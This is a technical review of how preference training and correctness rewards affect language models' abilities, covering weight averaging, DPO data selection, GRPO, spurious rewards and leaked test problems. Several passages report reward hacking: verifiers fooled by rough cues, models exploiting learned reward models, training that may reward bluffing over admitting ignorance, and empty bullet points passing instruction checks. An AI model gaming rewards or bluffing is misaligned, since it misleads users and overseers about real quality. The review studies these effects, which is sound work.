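The remedy that worked best in these experiments requires no extra training. Let $\theta_0$ be the model's parameters, or weights, before RLHF and $\theta$ the weights afterwards. The averaged model has the weights

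$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

The formula applies to each weight separately. If one weight was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.80 after it, then $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 0.65. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the old model, and setting it to 1 gives the new one. A developer can try many values in between and keep the one with the best balance of reward and test scores.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small add-on to the weights (LoRA), and penalising changes in the model's outputs. All of these reduced the losses but also reduced the reward. At a given level of reward, models lost less ability with averaging than with nearly all the other methods. Averaging also beat KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in PPO. Mixing in pretraining text, as PPO-ptx does, worked better than averaging for reading comprehension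 but worse for common sense and translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. The added text was still a tiny part of the 1.2-trillion-token corpus, and it may have contained little that exercised common sense or translation.

Lin and colleagues attribute the success of averaging two models to the models' reliance on partly different features of the input, each of which sometimes fails. The averaged model uses both sets of features, which are less likely to fail together. Averaging should help most where the two goals need similar features, which Lin and colleagues expected in the early layers, where a network represents words. When they split the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, averaging only the first block raised both the reward and the test scores. This experiment is better evidence for the explanation than the mathematics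 behind it, which covers a simple classifier.

They then gave each block its own $\alpha$ and applied the method to Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The change in win rate is about as large as the variation Ettinger and colleagues saw when they retested unchanged models, so it is safest to conclude only that averaging did no harm there. The paper recommends $\alpha = 0.2$ and reports that this value keeps all the reward, which is puzzling because by its own formula the averaged model has then moved only a fifth of the way from the old weights to the new ones. Either most of the benefit of RLHF comes from a small move toward the new weights, or they applied $\alpha$ to the old weights in the experiments.

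Averaging also worked on newer models. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged base models with their post-trained versions, so their results cover SFT and every later stage together. Post-training had lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Gemma-3 12B from 42.4% to 39.8%. The best average scored more than 4 points above the post-trained model, and so also above the base model, and it regained much of the calibration lost in post-training. However, the model followed instructions less well as the average moved closer to the base model.

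Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that averaging does not reliably prevent forgetting. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it. This is stricter than comparing MMLU scores, which stay the same if a model loses 50 facts and gains 50 others. The count has to be corrected for guessing, because a model that scores 70% on four-option questions both times would switch from right to wrong on about 3% of them by luck alone. After the correction, ordinary instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, worst on culture and general knowledge, along with clear gains in mathematics. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because an averaged model can have a higher total score and still have lost particular facts.

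### Which preference pairs do the damage

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in the training data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO for three passes over 43,835 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and repeated the run on different 5% subsets. The average in the table covers GSM8K, MMLU, IFEval, the programming test HumanEval and the science questions of ARC-Challenge.

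| Training data | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval | HumanEval | Average of five | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.9 | 68.8 | 80.6 | 66.5 | 76.9 | 61.6 |
| All pairs | 76.3 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 62.8 | 71.5 | 65.4 |
| Random 5% | 83.2 | 68.2 | 80.2 | 59.2 | 74.8 | 64.8 |
| 5% chosen by Kim and colleagues' method | 85.6 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 64.6 | 76.0 | 66.3 |
| 5% chosen by Selective DPO | 79.3 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 59.8 | 71.7 | 67.3 |

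Training on all the pairs cut the GSM8K score by 8.6 points, or about 114 of the test's 1,319 problems. Meta had already put the starting model through preference training, so the experiment shows the effect of a second round, with data from 2022. Many of the answers that people preferred then are probably worse than what this Llama model would write without the second round, and training towards them could be enough to lower its scores.

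The last column gives the share of about 2,350 held-out pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the answer that the human rater preferred. This is not a win rate, because nobody read any new answers from the trained models. A model can improve on this measure by making the rejected answers very improbable while its own writing stays the same or gets worse. The rise from 61.6% to 65.4% shows that the model learned something about the raters' choices from DPO, but it doesn't show that people would find the model more helpful.

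#### Length and quality in the DPO margin

Let $m$ be the margin that DPO widens between the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$, before multiplying by $\beta$. Let $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ be the average growth in log-probability per token for the two answers, relative to the reference model. Kim and colleagues rewrite the margin as

$$m = \bar r\,\Delta\ell + (\bar r_w - \bar r_l)\,\bar\ell$$

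Here $\Delta\ell$ is the length of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, in tokens, $\bar\ell$ is their average length, and $\bar r$ is the average of $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$. The first term depends on the difference in length. Kim and colleagues call the second the "quality term", because it grows only if the tokens of the preferred answer gain more on average than those of the rejected one.

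Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. The second term is zero because the two answers gained equally per token. But the first term is 0.05 × 200 = 10, and with $\beta = 0.1$ this cuts the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.31, even though the model has learned nothing about why the rater chose the longer answer. Such pairs are common because raters often choose longer answers. Calling the second term "quality" also overstates what it measures, since a friendlier tone would raise it as well as better reasoning would.

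To test whether length matters in practice, Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference in length between the two answers and trained a separate model on each fifth. The five-test average fell by 0.4 points for the fifth with the smallest differences and by 2.2 for the fifth with the largest, though the losses rose unevenly in between. The gap between the two answers in average log-probability per token under the starting model predicted the losses better. Training lowered the average by 0.1 points where this gap was near zero and by 3.5 where it was largest. They argue that a large gap is harmful in either direction. If the model already strongly favours the preferred answer, there is little left to learn and training only exaggerates that tendency. If it strongly favours the rejected answer, reversing that takes large changes to the weights.

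The fifths contained equal numbers of pairs, so the amount of training can't explain these differences. In this dataset, the most damaging pairs, those with the largest gaps, also taught the model least about the raters' preferences. They raised preference accuracy by 1.8 points, while each of the other four fifths raised it by at least 3.3.

#### How much the selection achieved

The final method combines these two properties with a third, how similar a pair's wording is to samples from the general tests, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest combined risk. Training on them lowered scores by 0.86 points on average, compared with 5.35 for the full dataset. But with a random 5%, the average drop was 2.09 points, so nearly three quarters of the improvement came from training on less data. Three passes over the full dataset take about 1,030 weight updates, but only about 51 over 5% of it.

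The remaining 1.2-point advantage over random selection is weakly supported. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the model trained on selected pairs solved nine more than the one trained on random pairs, which adds 1.1 points to the difference in the average. The model trained on selected pairs also scored 2.4 points higher on GSM8K and 1.7 points lower on IFEval. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, and Kim and colleagues tuned their method on held-out parts of the same tests.

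On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the selected pairs did only slightly less damage than random ones. Llama lost 5.4 points when trained on the full data, 1.1 on a random 5% and 0.9 on the selected 5%. The selected pairs raised preference accuracy more, to 56.1%, compared with 52.3% for random pairs and 53.9% for the full set.

However, using little data is not enough to prevent damage. Selective DPO, an earlier method that keeps the pairs that are easiest for other DPO models, also used 5% of the helpfulness data. It had the highest preference accuracy in the table but lost 5.2 points, almost as much as training on the full dataset. This fits the argument about pairs that the starting model already gets right.

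The full dataset also harms some models less than others. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same helpfulness pairs, its GSM8K score fell only from 84.1% to 83.9%, and its MMLU score fell by half a point. Checking only those two benchmarks would have missed the larger losses of 6 points on IFEval and 5 on HumanEval.

### The effect of β and of longer training

A larger $\beta$ should hold the policy closer to the reference model and so protect its other abilities. Kim and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 and found that larger values generally preserved more of the test scores, while smaller ones generally gave higher preference accuracy. In the PPO runs by Lin and colleagues, a larger KL penalty also partly reduced the losses. Below 0.05, the model would suddenly start refusing requests or writing unfinished sentences, and training collapsed before the reward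 reached its peak.

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports less orderly results. Pollanen trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values of $\beta$, from 0.0005 to 0.1, for 200 steps each. He tested them on GSM8K and 14 short probes, three of them on logic. Each probe subtracts the log-probability the model assigns to a wrong answer from the one it assigns to a right answer, so a positive result means the model favors the right answer.

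For Mistral-7B, GSM8K accuracy was highest at $\beta = 0.02$, where the average result on the logic probes was −0.02, down from +0.15 at $\beta = 0.012$. Pollanen concludes that a benchmark can improve while reasoning gets worse. That is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. He describes the logic result at $\beta = 0.02$ as strongly negative, but the −0.02 in his table is close to zero. The drop of 0.17 could also easily be chance, since five runs at a nearby $\beta$ had a standard deviation of about 0.13. The arithmetic probes, which are closer to what GSM8K tests, hardly changed.

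In LLaMA-2-7B, the models with the highest DPO margins did worst on the logic probes, with a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 values of $\beta$. Choosing the model with the best margin would therefore mean choosing one of the worst at logic. But this doesn't show that stronger training damaged logic. Pollanen treats a larger $\beta$ as more pressure to satisfy preferences, which reverses its usual role. Common training software also multiplies the margin by $\beta$ before reporting it. If his figures follow that convention, dividing by $\beta$ changes the Mistral margin from 1.4 to 2,800 at the smallest $\beta$ and from 8.3 to 83 at the largest. The models with the largest $\beta$ would then have moved least from the reference, as expected from the theory.

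Pollanen also tested whether the damage lasts. Mistral models trained for 200 steps at $\beta = 0.02$ and then 200 at 0.01 averaged −0.12 on the logic probes, while models trained only at 0.01, for 200 steps, averaged +0.29. He attributes the difference to the earlier exposure to a high $\beta$. But the first group also trained for twice as long, and he reports no run of 400 steps at 0.01 that would separate the two causes.

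The evidence on the amount of training is more consistent. Lin and colleagues' model lost more the longer its training went on, and most of the damage in Kim and colleagues' experiment disappeared when they used a twentieth of the data. Ivison and colleagues found earlier that GSM8K accuracy peaked after one pass of PPO while a judge's scores kept rising. In these cases preference measures could still be improving while accuracy fell, so this isn't quite over-optimisation, in which the quality that the reward stands for also falls.

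Some DPO-style training avoids the loss on GSM8K. *LSC-DPO* (2026), which introduces a variant of DPO, reports no drop from the SFT model's score with either Llama3-8B or Qwen3-8B. It attributes score changes to the combination of base model, preference data and training objective, which fits the difference between Kim and colleagues' Llama and Qwen results.

### Losses on tasks with an exact format

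Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, studied tasks on company filings where the form of the answer matters as much as its content. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B eight times with different random seeds, using a length-normalised form of DPO with an extra term that rewards imitating the preferred answer. In about two thirds of the 549 training pairs, the preferred answer was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened copy without the figures and dates. In the rest, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool.

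| Task (160 questions each) | Required answer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Company, section and date in fixed fields | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 |
| Tool call | A function name with its arguments | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 |
| Routing | One of five labels | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 |

Yuan wanted to show where ability was unaffected as well as where it declined. An ordinary significance test can't show that ability was unaffected, since "no significant difference" may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect one. Yuan therefore used equivalence testing. The researcher decides beforehand what change would be too small to matter, here 5 points either way, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within those limits. Extraction met this standard, but the tool-call task narrowly missed it because one of its two intervals extended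 to −5.3 points.

Partway through training, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under exact matching, mostly because the model had started to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When the script accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.8%. Li's GSM8K experiments had also shown that a change in answer format can look like a loss of accuracy.

Invalid labels explain only part of the loss on routing. By the end of training, 10.6% of the outputs were not valid labels, and another 25.8% were valid labels but the wrong ones. Counting every invalid label as correct would raise accuracy to only about 74%, some 20 points below where it began. Invalid labels, including inventions such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, peaked at 19.6% partway through training and then became less common, while wrong choices among the valid labels kept increasing. Final accuracy ranged from 49% to 77% across the eight runs, so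 a single run could have suggested either a moderate loss or a severe one.

Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because a bare label is least like the long answers that the training rewarded. Three tasks are too few to establish that, and extraction had another advantage, since many of its questions involved companies and sections that also appeared in the preference data. Every run included the imitation term, so its effect is unknown. The preferences were synthetic and easy to tell apart, and the training changed only a small part of the network.

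### Forgotten, badly formatted or suppressed

A model's score can drop because it has forgotten something, because it gives the right answer in a format the scoring script rejects, or because the usual prompt no longer brings out an ability it still has. More lenient scoring would fix a format problem, and a different prompt might bring the ability back, but forgotten knowledge has to be taught again.

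Answer format can't explain the whole loss for Kim and colleagues' Llama model. They scored multiple-choice tests by the probabilities of the options, so no script had to find an answer in the text, and MMLU still fell by 2.6 points. Format could matter more on GSM8K, where the model writes out its solution. The model's 10-point fall on IFEval shows that it had become worse at following instructions, including instructions about format, and this may have lowered its GSM8K score. But Qwen lost 6 points on IFEval and almost nothing on GSM8K, so a loss on one doesn't always come with a loss on the other. Kim and colleagues don't say what was wrong with the GSM8K answers that Llama no longer got right.

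The best evidence that preference training can suppress a skill without erasing it comes from the DPO version of Llama-3-8B, which two teams tested on GSM8K. It did worse than the SFT model when the prompt contained solved examples, but much better when the prompt only asked for each step. The two teams probably tested the same weights. If so, the model can't have forgotten the mathematics it failed to show in the first test.

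Research on supervised fine-tuning suggests the same thing. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that training on narrow data changes a model's outputs quickly but its internal representations much more slowly. In the meantime, the model behaves as if it had lost an ability that is still largely intact. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) similarly distinguishes a loss of access to all previously learned facts together from a slower erosion of each one. In some of its experiments, further fine-tuning on the new facts alone brought the old ones back. It also cites earlier studies in which a different prompt or a few old examples restored lost abilities. Neither paper tested preference training, but if it works the same way, short runs should mostly suppress abilities and long ones should start to erase them.

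The success of weight averaging doesn't settle whether the trained model still had the abilities it seemed to lose, because averaging puts some of the old weights back and could restore an ability that was completely gone. The same objection applies to *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), which repairs a fine-tuned model using only its weights from before and after training. In its example, medical training had badly damaged Qwen3.5-4B's mathematical ability. Simply moving the weights back towards the base model restored lost abilities but also removed what the model had just learned, so the method tries to separate the useful part of the change from the harmful part. Success would show that the gain and the damage lie in partly different changes to the weights, but not that the damaged model still had its mathematical ability.

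The explanation may also differ between methods. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six methods to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and examined their internal activations. In two of the models, DPO and ORPO made it harder for a simple classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones using those activations, while PPO and SimPO made little difference. ORPO also lowered one model's MT-Bench score from 6.3 to 2.1 out of 10. The activation measurements concern how a model represents preferences, so they can't show whether it can still do arithmetic.

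Suppression and format problems are more likely than forgetting to cause large, sudden drops on tests where the model writes its answer. Kim and colleagues' MMLU result is a more likely case of real forgetting, though training could also have shifted the probabilities of the options without erasing any facts. Researchers could test this directly with little compute. They could take the Llama model that lost 8.6 points on GSM8K, mark its answers leniently, try several prompts, and see whether training on a few dozen old examples restores the score much faster than the model could learn the mathematics from scratch.

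## Experiments that reward correct answers, and their effect on helpfulness

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, DPO on human comparisons lowered a Llama model's GSM8K score by 8.6 points. A method closely related to DPO raised another Llama model's GSM8K score by 26 points, but the "preferred" answer in each training pair was one whose final number matched the answer key, and no person compared the answers.

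The idea of learning from the answer key dates from the paper that introduced GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final number. They trained a second model, a verifier, to predict those labels. For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one it rated most likely to be right. This is best-of-$n$ sampling with a reward model trained on an answer key instead of human ratings.

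With enough training problems, the verifier helped about as much as making the language model 30 times larger. But it gave some wrong solutions high scores. With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the verifier had more solutions to choose from, up to about 400, and then began to fall, which is another case of over-optimisation. A large generator with a small verifier also did better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the verifier often relies on rough cues instead of checking the reasoning.

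### Training on right and wrong solutions

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained the language model itself, whereas a verifier only chooses among the model's solutions. They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each of GSM8K's training problems and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They used the DPO loss plus a term that directly raises the probability of the correct solution. The updated model then wrote new solutions for the next round. The test prompt asked for written steps and a set answer format, and it contained no solved examples.

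| Training | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Ordinary DPO on the first round's pairs | 61.8 |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 63.5 |
| SFT on the right solutions from the pairs | 65.2 |
| DPO with the extra term, one round | 73.1 |
| DPO with the extra term, four rounds | 81.6 |

Ordinary DPO gained only 6 points from the same pairs, so correct labels alone were not enough. The probability of the correct solutions fell during that run, as it did for the two correct answers in the printer example. The extra term prevented this drop.

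Voting produced more than half of the 26-point gain without any training. When the original model answered each problem 32 times and a script took the most common answer, it scored 70.7%. The final model scored 88.7% with the same voting, so training still added something.

### A group-relative update, worked through

RLVR drops the pairs and rewards each fresh answer according to a check. Its usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a cheaper form of PPO. PPO compares each answer's reward with an estimate from an extra model, typically about as large as the policy. In GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to one question, and the group's own average serves as the estimate. The advantage of answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

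$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the muffin problem, whose correct answer is $254. The table shows each answer's advantage under a correctness check and under an invented reward model that favours friendly explanations.

| Answer | Correctness reward | Advantage | Reward-model score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
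| Curt working, $254 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Friendly explanation, $234 | 0 | −0.58 | 3 | +1.34 |
| Plain explanation, $276 (forgets the unsold muffins) | 0 | −0.58 | 2 | +0.45 |
| Bare number, $127 (forgets the price) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.34 |

The correctness rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the right answer's normalized reward is (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73. The update makes the tokens of that answer more probable and those of the other three less probable. With the reward model's scores, the same algorithm makes the right answer less probable and the friendly wrong one more probable.

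Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Under the correctness check, the friendly answer's correct step of adding 14 and 9 therefore becomes less probable along with its faulty multiplication. For each token, GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

minus a KL penalty. Here $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops rewarding an increase once a token is 20% more probable than before, and stops rewarding a decrease at 20% less.

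If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. By the covariance rule, a correctness reward gives an average push towards correct answers of $p(1-p)$ at accuracy $p$, and dividing by the standard deviation changes this to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At 95% accuracy the push is 0.22 instead of 0.05, so GRPO puts extra weight on questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) describes a later variant without this division. *AgentMath* (2025) leaves out the KL penalty to encourage exploration, so its objective has no term that preserves ungraded habits, such as a readable style.

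GRPO raised the GSM8K score of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath-Instruct from 82.9% to 88.2% when the model wrote out its reasoning. The starting model had already received supervised training in mathematics, and the questions used in GRPO were related to GSM8K and MATH. The reward came from a learned model trained on labels produced by checking answers.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek replaced the learned reward model for reasoning problems with simple rules that checked the final answer and the format, because a model trained at large scale tends to exploit a learned reward model. DeepSeek trained a base model this way without any prior SFT to produce R1-Zero. Its score on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem.

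### Whether this is still RLHF

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) set out the objectives of RLHF and RLVR side by side, and the clearest difference is the source of the reward. RLHF uses a model trained on human preferences, while RLVR might give 1 point if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, calls GRPO "an RLHF method". That is understandable, since GRPO works with any reward, including a model of human preferences, but the label doesn't fit when the reward comes from an answer key.

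By this definition, correctness training without human preferences is not RLHF. People write the problems and the answer keys, but nobody chooses which of two answers they prefer. Pang and colleagues' method isn't RLHF either, because it uses a loss from preference training but ranks the answers in each pair by correctness.

The answer to the opening question depends on how RLHF is defined. If it includes training that rewards correct answers, then RLHF clearly raises GSM8K scores. But GSM8K is no longer an extrinsic evaluation in that case, since it measures what the training rewarded, and a higher score doesn't show whether people find the model more helpful. If RLHF includes only training on human preferences, then a gain that comes from checking answers isn't evidence for the benefits of human feedback.

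### New ability or better odds

Shao and colleagues examined why GRPO had improved DeepSeekMath. On GSM8K and MATH, the model's most common answer over many attempts was correct more often after GRPO, but the share of problems it solved at least once did not rise. They concluded that training had probably made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without improving its fundamental abilities.

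*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same test on many more models, using problems in mathematics and programming and questions about images. With one attempt per problem, the RLVR models beat the base models they were trained from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of harder mathematical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

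An example with two problems shows how both results can hold. A base model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and the other on 2%. After training, it solves the easier problem on 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 128 attempts falls from about 96% to 50%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the score when a model has hundreds of tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had 25 such problems and produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The RLVR model also had 25, and did so for 23.

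The narrowing is a little surprising in theory. When the reward is correctness, the exact optimum $\pi^*$ multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so accuracy on each training problem and the chance of solving it at least once in several attempts can only rise. Any loss must come from training that doesn't reach this optimum. For example, if none of the sampled answers to a hard problem is right, that problem contributes nothing to the update, but updates from other problems still change the model's behaviour on it.

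Other results suggest the opposite. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that rewards for correct answers took a Qwen model past its original performance ceiling on newly generated arithmetic problems. They treat success within 16 attempts as a plausible ceiling, but Yue and colleagues found that some base models needed many more attempts to catch up. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum. Yue and colleagues limit their own conclusion to the methods of the time, and found that training on a stronger model's solutions added new ability. In either case, someone who asks a question once benefits from the gain on the first attempt.

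### Random rewards and leaked test questions

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards, some of them deliberately useless. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
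| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

A reward decided by coin toss is unrelated to whether an answer is correct, so the reward itself can't explain a 21-point gain. Llama and OLMo models trained the same way improved little or got worse.

Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often reasons by writing Python code, which it can't run. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%, so the training seemed to bring out a useful habit. But writing code more often can't explain the whole gain, because if those two accuracies had stayed fixed, writing code every time would have raised the score by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%.

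The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* points to GRPO's clipping as the reason random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits. With a 20% limit on relative increases in a token's probability, a token at 0.90 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit, while a token at 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. Random updates can therefore favour what the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's outputs are. This change in variety may also have contributed to the 19-point gain that Leng and colleagues found after PPO.

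#### Evidence of leaked problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had been trained on problems from the MATH-500 test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and had it generate the rest. It reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly, about the same as Llama.

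They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, rewarding correct answers gave steady gains, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse at mathematics. This is good evidence that leaked problems matter, but weaker evidence that they explain everything, because long sums like these also leave little room for the varied reasoning habits that help on competition problems.

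The prompt format inflated some gains too. The Qwen base models scored much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template than without it, and Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only recovered the score it already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained for better reasoning should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model's prompt includes solved examples or asks for written steps, since neither requires training.

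Researchers still disagree about why random or wrong rewards can raise scores. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) holds that such rewards lead Qwen to retrieve stored answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, lists clipping, leaked problems and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations, and describes the question as open. It also cites gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens, which contain no problem to remember. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, so the prompt alone can bring out behaviour that random updates then reinforce.

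The reviewers warned that any reward can look useful when the benchmark is older than the model. This applies to GSM8K, which dates from 2021, and to preference training. If a recent Qwen model gains several points on GSM8K after training on human comparisons, the comparisons may have contributed little. A second run with shuffled labels would show how much they contributed.

### What correctness training does to chat, instructions and facts

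DeepSeek published scores for several intermediate versions of R1, which help separate the effects of the two kinds of reward. SFT on a few thousand conversational examples of reasoning produced Dev1, and reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning produced Dev2. A broader round of SFT produced Dev3, and training on correctness and preference rewards together produced the final R1.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
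|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MMLU | 88.8 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

R1-Zero, which was trained almost entirely by rewarding correct answers, was excellent at competition mathematics but poor at chat. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For later versions, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer answers in one language.

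The exam scores and the chat scores improved largely at different stages of training. From Dev1 to Dev2, AIME rose by 15 points and MMLU by 2, while one chat test rose, the other fell, and IFEval hardly changed. From Dev3 to R1, AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7, while AIME rose by only 1.7 and MMLU fell by 0.2.

Those last chat gains don't show that people liked R1 better. DeepSeek got the preference labels for helpfulness by prompting one of its earlier models in the format of Arena-Hard, one of the two tests that improved. DeepSeek also used the preference reward only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on it risked reward hacking.

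SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, is the table's most direct measure of factual reliability. The score fell after the conversational SFT and recovered by 10 points with reasoning-oriented reinforcement learning, so in this case the reinforcement learning did not reduce factual accuracy. But a score that counts only correct answers doesn't measure how often a model makes up an answer. If training gives one point for each correct answer and a model has a 10% chance of guessing right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and an honest "I don't know" earns nothing. Such training could therefore encourage bluffing without lowering the SimpleQA score.

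#### Following instructions while solving problems

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems that tests whether models trained for reasoning still follow users' instructions. The problems, 90 of them from GSM8K, come with added instructions that a script can check, such as avoiding commas or answering in Chinese. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction in 50.7% of the prompts.

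Fu and colleagues also trained models themselves, which is better evidence about cause. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Followed every instruction | Average maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Correctness reward | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| Correctness and format rewards | 14.5 | 24.8 |
| SFT on long reasoning | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| SFT, then correctness reward | 7.6 | 32.8 |

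Correctness training doubled this model's accuracy in mathematics, but the number of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 67 to 44. The other three trained models started at about 10% and lost between two and eight prompts, which could be due to chance. SFT on long reasoning harmed the 7-billion-parameter model more than the reward did, and adding the reward afterwards made almost no difference. A small extra reward for using the required thinking markers recovered most of the loss, but the gain in mathematics was smaller.

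They also argue that models sacrifice one goal for the other, because fewer answers are both right and compliant than are only one of the two. But that pattern would appear even without a trade-off. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, was right on 32% of the prompts and compliant on 28%. If the two were unrelated, 9% of its answers would be both, 23% only right and 19% only compliant.

Their experiments on length are more convincing. They continued correctness training on a small distilled model with different limits on answer length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, compliance rose from 17.1% to 19.0% and accuracy fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With 8,000 tokens, compliance fell to 14.3% and accuracy rose to 39.8%. Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, so the model was able to follow many of the instructions it had previously missed,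 but the repetition also lowered its accuracy by 6 points. People who set a format usually need an answer that is both right and in that format, and *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) examines whether models still give such answers after training.

Directly rewarding compliance with checkable instructions can raise a model's score while making it less helpful. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that even leading models can get full marks on tests of such compliance for responses with little content. For example, a script that checks for three bullet points will accept three empty remarks. Public models trained on this kind of reward satisfied more constraints than before, but the quality of their responses fell.

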